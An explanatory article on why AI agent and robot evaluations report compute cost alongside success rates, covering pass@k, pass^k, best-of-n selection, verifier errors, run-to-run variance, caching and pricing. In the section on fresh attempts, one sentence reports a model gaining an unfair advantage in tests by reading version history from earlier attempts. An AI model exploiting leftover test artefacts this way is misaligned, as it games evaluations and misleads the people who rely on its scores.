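# Reporting compute cost alongside task success when comparing AI agents and robots

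## What a success rate leaves out

A success rate is the share of tasks that an AI system completes correctly. Developers report one at nearly every release, and researchers and buyers use it to compare systems. For example, a coding assistant might fix 70% of the bugs in a test collection, or a robot arm might put a cup on a shelf in 19 out of 20 trials. Neither figure includes how many times the system tried, how much text its model processed, how long the work took or how much it cost.

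Leaving out compute cost did little harm when AI systems gave one short answer to each question. It matters more now that a system can work on a single problem for hours and discard ten answers before submitting one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, notes that most public leaderboards (ranked tables of systems) still order them by one outcome score.

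### Agents, benchmarks and tokens

The systems at issue are mostly agents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. It uses tools such as a web browser, makes decisions in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the job. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and the more a language model, rather than a fixed program, controls what happens next.

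A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it that makes it an agent is called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness. When an agent repairs software, for example, the model writes a command to open a file, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then writes an edit, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests. This loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. Published tables often obscure this. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, names its 12 agents after their models, though it warns that the harness is part of what it measures. If a scaffold runs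 every task five times without this being reported, the table attributes the gain to the model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a defined starting point and a criterion for success. A grader, which can be a program, a second model or a person, applies the criterion. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs, the tasks are real problem reports from public Python projects. The grader runs the project's tests, and a repair passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do. A good grader checks the state of the world and ignores the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

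An attempt is one run of an agent at one task from a fresh start. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. The simplest way to score a whole benchmark is to run the agent once on every task and divide the number of passes by the number of tasks. *FrontierCS 2* does this, and counts every attempt without a passing final submission as a failure. Other evaluators make several attempts at each task and average the results. Both methods give a failed attempt zero credit, whether it went wrong from the beginning or the scaffold cut it off one step before the right answer.

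Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, are the usual measure of the work in an attempt; dollars and hours are alternatives. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Some models also write reasoning tokens, which are working notes that the user pays for but never sees. An agent's model usually has to process the growing record of its own work at each step, so a two-line repair can use a great many tokens. Discarded answers also cost money. An older OpenAI interface has a setting that makes the model generate several candidates and return only some of them, and the tokens in the rest still count as usage.

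### Two agents at 70%

Suppose two agents are tested on a benchmark of 100 software repairs. Agent A attempts each repair once. Agent B attempts each repair ten times, and its built-in checker program picks one result to submit for grading, a practice called best-of-n. Each attempt costs 20 cents for either agent, and the checker is free.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Published success rate | 70% | 70% |
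| Attempts behind it | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total spending | $20 | $200 |
| Success rate with one attempt per task | 70% | 35% |
| Success rate with ten attempts per task and the checker | 85% | 70% |

Only the top row appears in the two announcements, and many people will act on it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, about its draft guidance on such tests. It lists deployers, developers and third-party evaluators as the main audience for the guidance, and says the results inform decisions such as procurement.

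A buyer with 10,000 bugs to fix would think the agents equally good and perhaps choose Agent B because its maker offers better support. If the buyer runs Agent B as its maker did in the test, the bill is $20,000, compared with $2,000 for Agent A. If the buyer runs it once per bug, as most people who had seen only the score would, the bill falls to $2,000, but the agent fixes 3,500 bugs instead of 7,000. The checker may also work less well on the buyer's own software, which may have few good tests, than on the benchmark, where every task came with them.

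A researcher who saw only the success rates would make a different mistake, crediting Agent B's design for a gain that came from extra attempts. Suppose last year's version scored 35% with one attempt per task, and this year's adds a component that draws up a plan before the agent touches any code. With one attempt, Agent B still scores 35%, so the planner made no measurable difference on the benchmark. The published score doubled because the agent now tries each task ten times and chooses well among the results. The researcher would also judge the two designs equally good, although Agent A scores higher wherever the table compares them at the same number of attempts.

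Now suppose the tasks are break-ins to practice computer networks, and a safety evaluator must judge how much damage someone could do with each agent. An evaluator who took 70% as what both agents can achieve would rate them equally dangerous. But an attacker could try more than once, and with ten attempts Agent A reaches 85%. The attacker may not even need the checker, since a successful break-in tends to be obvious to the person who carried it out. The table doesn't show what a hundred attempts would achieve. The evaluator could also overestimate the danger of Agent B by supposing that someone with very little money could get 70% out of it.

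### Three meanings of "trying again"

The ten attempts in the example all began from scratch. People also say a system "tried again" in two different situations, and a score can depend heavily on which of them the rules allowed.

A fresh attempt carries nothing over from earlier ones. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, describes how this works for coding agents. After a failure, the controlling program restores the original instructions and workspace, passes on no information from the earlier run, and stops at the first verified success or at a fixed cap. This discards both what the agent learned and any damage it did. Restoring everything is difficult. Anthropic reports that in some of its internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. A clean start also doesn't by itself make attempts statistically independent, which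 Huang treats as a separate assumption. For example, ten attempts can all fail because the test machine has too little memory for the job.

A resubmission is another answer submitted within the same attempt. The agent keeps its notes, its files and its memory of earlier answers, and may either refine its last answer or try a different approach. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, under two sets of rules. Under the first, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and had to judge whether it was done. Under the second, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one.

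These two rules test different abilities. An agent that is told each time it answers incorrectly can proceed by elimination, and on a question with five options it is certain to reach the right answer by its fifth submission. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of the general-knowledge exam they used. Outside a benchmark, a programmer with a thorough set of tests gets this feedback automatically, but a mathematician working on an unproved conjecture gets it only if a proof checker can provide it.

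For robots, a retry usually means repeating a failed movement. For example, the gripper misses a cup and knocks it over, then the arm reaches for it again. Nobody resets the scene, so the new try begins with the object wherever the failure left it, which may be harder to reach or on the floor. *PEAfowl* (2026), which presents a control system for two-armed robots, sets out typical rules. The robot may repeat a missed grasp if the object is still visible and within reach, but it fails the trial if it takes more than two minutes or a person has to correct it. The system acts on what its cameras currently show and has no component for detecting failure, so it can try a second grasp without registering that the first one missed.

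Such a retry uses up time more than tokens, so the two-minute limit is in effect the robot's budget. Robotics papers often use "attempt" for each try within a trial, which adds to the confusion. *FAR* (2026) allows up to five attempts per trial in its simulated tests of recovery from failure. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot move objects between deep bins, and recorded both the share of trials it completed in one continuous attempt with no retry and the share it completed within three attempts. A paper that gave only the second figure would make its robot look better than a rival whose makers gave only the first.

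### Two opposite errors

Leaving out compute use can make a system look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues point out that because a language model's output varies, simply calling the model several times can raise accuracy without any improvement in the design. Elaborate agents usually make many calls to draft, criticise, revise and vote, so some of their advantage over plainer agents may come from the number of calls rather than their arrangement. A label such as pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, at least shows the number of attempts, but readers who see only a percentage will tend to assume one attempt.

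Evaluations have to stop at some limit on tokens, steps or time, and a hidden limit makes a system look less capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues liken a tight limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, since a failure may mean only that the budget ran out. *More compute, more capability*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that if success was still rising when the evaluation stopped, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do. The way the budget is divided also matters. The same number of tokens can go into one long attempt, with room to notice and repair a mistake, or into several short ones. If a task needs a long attempt, the system may fail it no matter how many short ones it gets.

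Both errors can occur in the same comparison. In the invented example, the published success rates are accurate, but they make Agent B look better than it is because its ten attempts go unreported, and they understate what Agent A can do because it was limited to one. The remedies for these errors partly conflict. Giving every system the same small compute budget makes the comparison fair but gives a poor estimate of what each system can do. If developers can use as much compute as they want, the results may come closer to the limits of the technology, but the ranking will partly reflect how much compute each developer used. Evaluators can reduce this conflict, without choosing a single correct budget, by publishing the compute used and the success rate at more than one compute level.

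### What the score is for

How much spending an evaluator should allow depends on the question being asked. The International Network's guide puts a test's purpose first because the purpose shapes every later decision about the test. A success rate may be meant to answer any of three questions.

Safety evaluators usually want to know the most a system can do, which calls for generous budgets, repeated attempts and instructions adapted to the model. The guide accepts that they may need to adjust the instructions from run to run, provided they document each change. Small budgets are also useful in this work. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at the high end of the budget range indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while those at the low end indicate what people with few resources could do.

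A buyer needs to know what the system costs to use. A success rate achieved with a generous compute budget is misleading unless the buyer intends to pay for that much compute. The test should resemble the intended use, with the same limits and the same means of checking answers, and the total cost should include failed attempts. Kapoor and colleagues call this downstream evaluation, and argue that much of the confusion about cost comes from failing to distinguish it from evaluation that helps researchers improve models.

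To judge which design is better, a researcher needs the designs to use the same amount of compute, or at least have their use recorded. Otherwise, a design might appear better only because it used more compute. Identical conditions can still be unfair. The International Network's guide warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt gives an evaluator little information about what it could do with a suitable one. A token limit can similarly favour one design over another.

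Several kinds of evidence help show how much these omissions distort real comparisons. Probability theory describes how success should grow with the number of attempts, under assumptions that real agents only partly meet. Controlled experiments vary the budget of a fixed model, or compare an elaborate agent with simply repeating attempts. They are the best way to separate causes, but they cover few systems. Leaderboards that publish cost cover many more, with less control over how each developer ran its entry. Robot trials are small because they are slow, but they take into account elapsed time and the physical consequences of failure. Audits of published evaluations record how often developers disclose attempts, budgets and spending.

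## First-try success, repeated attempts and best-of-n

Agent B scored 35% with one attempt per repair and 70% with ten attempts and a checker. Researchers use different measures for single and repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of completing a given task on each attempt. Pass@1, or first-try success, is p. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero, unless p is 0 or 1. A benchmark's score on any of these measures is the average over its tasks.

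### Estimating the measures

Evaluators estimate p by making n attempts at a task and counting the successes, c. The estimate of pass@1 is c/n. Putting c/n into the pass@k formula in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average for k > 1. For example, if p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator who makes two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% for these outcomes, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 62.5%.

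Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias. It is the share of all possible selections of k attempts, out of the n recorded, that contain at least one success. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

because C(n − c, k) counts the selections made up entirely of failures. Counting the selections made up entirely of successes gives the matching estimator for the other measure:

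pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds on three of ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.30. Of the 45 ways to select two attempts, 21 contain only failures and 3 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07. Substituting 0.3 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^2 and p^2 would have given 0.51 and 0.09. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace the error this causes in pass^k to selections that contain the same recorded attempt twice, which is not equivalent to making a new attempt. Counting selections does not work for either metric when k is larger than n, so ten attempts cannot give a value for pass@100 without a further assumption about how success grows with k.

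Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019, generating exactly k programs for each problem. Chen and colleagues, who were introducing OpenAI's Python-writing model Codex, wanted steadier numbers, so they later estimated pass@k from 200 attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, which they named HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, depends on k. One of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. A developer that publishes both numbers may have configured the model differently for each.

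Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. They argued that pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out the one good solution, but that a company whose agent issues refunds needs it to act correctly every time. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

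### Two agents at 50%

A first-try rate does not show how success is spread over the tasks. An agent that always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the rest has the same expected first-try rate as one that solves every task half the time.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

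A user who can check the answers and is willing to retry would much prefer the second agent. If the user has to accept the first answer, both agents would do equally well on average, but the user could learn which jobs not to give the first agent.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured where real coding agents fall between these extremes. It tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, solved 34.4% of the tasks on the first try in the scaffold it was trained with. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%, so the tasks must differ greatly in how hard they are for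 this agent. In a typical set of five attempts, it fails 47% of the tasks every time, solves 15.5% every time and has mixed results on the other 37%. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a simpler scaffold, had mixed results on only 27%, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Differences in difficulty also explain why success rates keep rising slowly over thousands of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that pass@k, which they call coverage, usually kept rising. One small model's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of programming-contest problems. On a single task, each extra attempt cuts the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, so success should approach 100% quickly. But on a benchmark, the easy tasks are solved early and the remaining ones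 are increasingly hard, which slows the rise. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that a benchmark with an average first-try success rate of s cannot have a pass@k above 1 − (1 − s)^k, and reaches that value only if all its tasks are equally hard. They also show that when difficulty follows one common family of distributions, the share of tasks still unsolved shrinks only as a power of k.

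The choice of k can decide whether a system appears to have improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on about 500 simulated business tasks. First-try success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five areas of business. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20, although the trained model still looked better on pass^k. They think training mostly made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already do some of the time. A ranking by pass@20 would not have shown that improvement, which is probably the one most customers would notice.

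### How many attempts retrying takes

An agent that retries until it succeeds, up to a cap of k attempts, always makes the first one. It makes the second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, and the third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − p)^2. The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + … + (1 − p)^(k − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

With p = 0.3 and a cap of ten attempts, the agent makes 3.2 attempts on average and succeeds 97% of the time. Running ten attempts in parallel gives the same success rate but always uses all ten, though it may finish sooner.

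If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, an agent that stops at its first success or after k attempts makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average. The numerator is pass@k, the agent's chance of success, so dividing the average by that chance leaves 1/p attempts per success, whatever the cap. On a single task, retrying this way therefore uses no more attempts per success than trying once. At p = 0.3, both average 3.3 attempts per success. Running ten attempts in parallel averages 10.3, counting each batch with at least one successful attempt as one success.

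This result does not hold when a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty for the agent. With a cap of ten attempts, the agent that always solves half the tasks and never the rest makes one attempt at each task it can solve and ten at each task it cannot, an average of 5.5 attempts per task and 11 per success. With a cap of one, it needs two attempts per success. The agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task needs two with either cap. A high cap raises the number of attempts per success mainly because of tasks the agent was never going to solve, and nobody knows in advance which those are. The formula also counts attempts rather than tokens, and a failed attempt may run much longer than a successful one.

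All these formulas assume that attempts at a task are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely once p is known. Suppose an agent needs a download server that is down on half of all days, and that it succeeds 60% of the time when the server is up. Its overall first-try rate is 30%, and the formula for pass@10 gives 97%. But ten attempts made on the same day will include a success only about 50% of the time. Bay and Yearick measured this dependence in published logs of repeated sampling and found it close to zero. That is reassuring for language models answering questions, but less so for agents that depend on websites and other outside services.

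### Choosing the right answer

A user usually has to pick one of the k answers. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score if an oracle, a judge that never errs, picks the answer. Best-of-n, which Agent B used, replaces the oracle with a selection method that can make mistakes. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* describes a common version, in which a trained verifier scores each solution and the one with the highest score is selected.

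The success rate from repeated attempts can depend heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from an improved version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt. When they used the benchmark's own tests to choose a program, the success rate rose to 77.5%. When they chose the program the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it rose to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain from using the tests.

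Brown and colleagues found the same gap at a larger scale. In their best-known result, an open model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. The benchmark's grading tests were also used to select the successful repairs, and a programmer with an open bug may not have such tests. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the tasks had flaky tests, which could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those tasks out gave similar results. On mathematics problems, where they had no automatic check, they tried selecting answers by majority voting and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 lifted coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from any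 selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The same caution applies to their price comparison. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This compares pass@5 with pass@1, so the saving is available only to someone whose tests identify a correct attempt as well as the benchmark's do.

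### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Let a be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a hard task has p = 0.1 and a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, about 10 are right and accepted, and about 9 of the 90 wrong ones are accepted too, so 10 in 19 accepted answers, or 53%, are right. More attempts make the system more likely to return an answer, but the first accepted answer is right 53% of the time however many attempts it took, because every attempt has the same odds.

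| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 53% | 47% | under 0.1% |

Unlike more attempts, a better verifier can raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it accepts only 1% of wrong answers, that share rises from 53% to 92%.

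Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this argument on real models. They let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, which average fewer than eight per problem. They then ran the accepted programs through a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have closed the gap.

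They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm, even when attempts are free. With harm set at four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Part of the reason is again that tasks vary in difficulty. With a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 91% of the time on a task with p = 0.5, but only 9% of the time on one with p = 0.01. The easy tasks finish early, so the answers accepted later come mostly from the hard ones. These numbers of attempts are dated, since they come from older models writing short functions, and they varied between models. For some model families, the share of wrong acceptances grew slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to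 any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. A formal proof checker avoids it because it accepts only valid proofs.

Later work measures the verifier itself. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimates a verifier's error rates, then uses them to decide how many answers to generate, from which models, and how often to call the verifier. It accounts for the fact that a verifier may repeat its mistake when it checks the same answer again. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) puts uncertainty bands around the whole curve of accuracy against number of attempts, where accuracy is how often the answer the verifier chose is correct.

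### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no verifier. The system makes many attempts and returns the most common final answer. This helps when errors are scattered across many different answers. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97%, however its errors are distributed. If no wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always return the right answer. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always return that answer, and a single attempt would do better.

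Bay and Yearick show that the accuracy of majority voting levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts, after which further attempts use more compute and can even lower the score. This fits the plateau that Brown and colleagues reported but did not fully explain. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can do better than voting when the correct answer is rare, because it can still recognise that answer. Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two correct software repairs may share no lines, so agents that write code cannot simply vote on the text. Developers sometimes publish majority-vote scores, which are neither first-try rates nor pass@k.

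### Run-to-run randomness

Most papers estimate pass@1 by running an agent once on each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent built on Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a developer could report a five-point improvement without changing the agent.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the randomness, even though the model then always picks the most probable next token. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling, can occasionally change a token, and the agent then builds on that change. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework, and then phrased its next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and produced a broken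 fix, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The more scores vary between runs, the more runs are needed to detect a gain. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gain of one point takes 36 runs of each agent, a gain of two points takes nine, a gain of five takes two, and a gain of ten takes one. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Many published improvements are two or three points and were measured with a single run of each agent.

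Running a benchmark more times reduces only one kind of uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions the benchmark includes, so two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

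Milletarì and Kundu give the formula. If an evaluator makes N attempts at each of M tasks drawn at random from some population, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + q/(M·N)

where τ² is the variance of the success probability from task to task, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. Only the second term shrinks with more attempts. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too confident. For someone who wants to know how an agent will do on new work, additional tasks are usually worth more than additional attempts.

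Very small samples can also mislead. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, the usual formulas put both its estimated success rate and the standard error at zero. Yet an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

### Limiting the rounds in each attempt

Pass@k also ignores the length of each attempt, although some tasks need long ones. An agent that must first find out who directed a film cannot find the director's nationality with one search. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when the agent can interact with its tools for at most T rounds per attempt. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, with successes counted separately for each T. In theory, the measure cannot fall as k or T rises, provided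 the agent behaves the same way whatever its limit.

One study compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning, making 64 attempts at each question with several numbers of rounds, up to five. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, both versions gained little from more than two rounds. With five rounds and one attempt, the original model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. The trained model overtook the original at around four attempts and led by 81% to 77% at 64.

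Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave their agent new abilities, the opposite of what Milletarì and Kundu found for theirs. The evidence for new abilities is thin, because the trained model solved only five questions that the original did not, while the original solved one that the trained model did not. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also does not show that a model cannot solve it, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt will fail 64 times in a row more often than not. The measure is still useful because it separates the number of attempts from their length. Experiments are needed to determine how best to divide a fixed budget between the two.

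### What theory can settle

If a developer reports only a pass@10 of 70%, the first-try success rate could be anywhere from 11%, if all the tasks are equally hard, to 70%, if the agent solves the same 70% of tasks on every attempt. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task would remove most of this uncertainty and let readers calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts made.

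Buyers cannot use a formula to determine how often a verifier will be wrong on their own work, or whether failures on that work will have a common cause.

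## Counting the cost and setting it beside success

The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort, since one attempt may take a minute and another several hours. To compare systems of different sizes and designs, evaluators need a unit for measuring compute and a rule for what to count. Either choice can change which system looks better.

### Units of cost

| Unit | What it leaves out | Who needs it most |
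|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The size and price of the model | Anyone who wants to recompute a bill |
| Model calls | The length of each call | Developers who limit an agent's steps |
| Floating-point operations | Prices, idle hardware and the cost of tools | Researchers comparing designs |
| Dollars | The work behind the price | Buyers |
| Elapsed time | The number of machines working at once | People waiting for a result, robot operators |
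| Energy | Everything else on the bill, such as hardware | Data-centre operators, makers of battery-powered robots |

Tokens are the easiest unit to record, because providers usually report them with each response. An output token usually costs several times as much as an input token, and reasoning tokens count as output, so a one-line answer can be expensive if it follows long reasoning. Token totals are a poor way to compare models, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one, and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

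Counting model calls, the requests that a scaffold sends to the model, is simpler still, but one call may process 500 tokens and another 500,000. The measured gap between two systems can therefore depend on the unit. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) connected the same model to simulated robots in two ways. On tasks that both versions completed, the more expensive one used 2.0 times as many calls and 2.9 times as many input tokens, and cost 2.2 times as much.

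Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the multiplications and additions a computer performs. A model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2N FLOPs for each token it generates, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion FLOPs per token, or 280 trillion for 20,000 tokens. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it activates. This estimate leaves out the extra work of relating each new token to a long text, which matters for agents with long records. Outsiders also can't apply it to most commercial models, because the developers keep the parameter counts secret.

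Elapsed time, often called wall-clock time, includes waiting for websites, test programs and busy servers. It matters to a person who needs an answer today, and to a factory whose robot arm can do only one job at a time. It can also make a wasteful system look efficient, since ten attempts in parallel may take little longer than one. Energy use depends on the hardware, how many users share it and whether the total includes cooling. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot measure its energy use.

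### What caching does to a bill

An agent's model rereads its growing record at each step, so the input adds up quickly. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each one. It reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 1.05 million over all 20 steps. Only 100,000 of these are new. Providers can store the results of processing the earlier text and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. This is called caching, and providers charge less for cached tokens.

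In September 2026, OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra were $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run with one million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 20,000 output tokens would cost $2.90. The 100,000 new input tokens would cost $1.00, the 900,000 cached ones $0.90 and the output $1.00. Without caching, the input would cost $10 and the total would be $11. Neither total includes the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text in the cache.

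Two agents with the same token totals can have bills that differ almost fourfold, because providers discount text they can reuse from a cache. The discount depends on details that have little to do with the agent's ability. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of every request changes the beginning of the text, so the provider cannot reuse what follows. If an agent waits an hour for a test to finish, the provider may have cleared the cache.

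The cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps. If the agent above takes 40 steps instead of 20, it reads 4.1 million tokens, almost four times as many. With 1,000 output tokens per step, the bill is $7.90, and $3.90 of that is for cached input. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, argues that re-reading cached input is the biggest cost to developers who run agents, although it costs the provider almost nothing. If so, the bill for a long run is a poor measure of the computation it used.

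### The dispute over dollars

*AI Agents That Matter* gives two reasons for researchers to control for compute rather than price when they compare models. A benchmark result should stay the same over time, but prices tend to fall. Comparing by price also favours large companies, which may be able to run a model more cheaply.

The same paper argues that buyers should measure price, because substitutes for it mislead. For example, the developer Mistral published a chart comparing models by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same to run as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral. Developers who can choose their own substitute for cost can choose one that makes their model look better.

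A model may have no single price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found one model with three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the price listed by a comparison site and resellers' prices. List prices also leave out discounts for caching, for work that can wait and for large contracts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports input prices across models from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, with a median that fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

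A single average price per token is especially misleading for agents. Zhu's index uses a common convention of three input tokens for every output token. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, that mix costs $20 per million tokens, which would put the run in the example above at $20.40 instead of $2.90. The estimate is too high because the run has 50 input tokens for every output token, and most of the input is cached.

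The way a benchmark presents its questions can also distort cost. The NovelQA benchmark gives a model a whole novel once, followed by all the questions about it. *AI Agents That Matter* compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieval, in which a program finds the relevant passages and the model reads only those. The two methods were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much when all the questions were asked together, as in NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much when they were asked one at a time, as a reader would ask them. Caching would narrow that gap for questions asked in quick succession.

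### How fast the price of a score is falling

Cost figures can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) bases this estimate on the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

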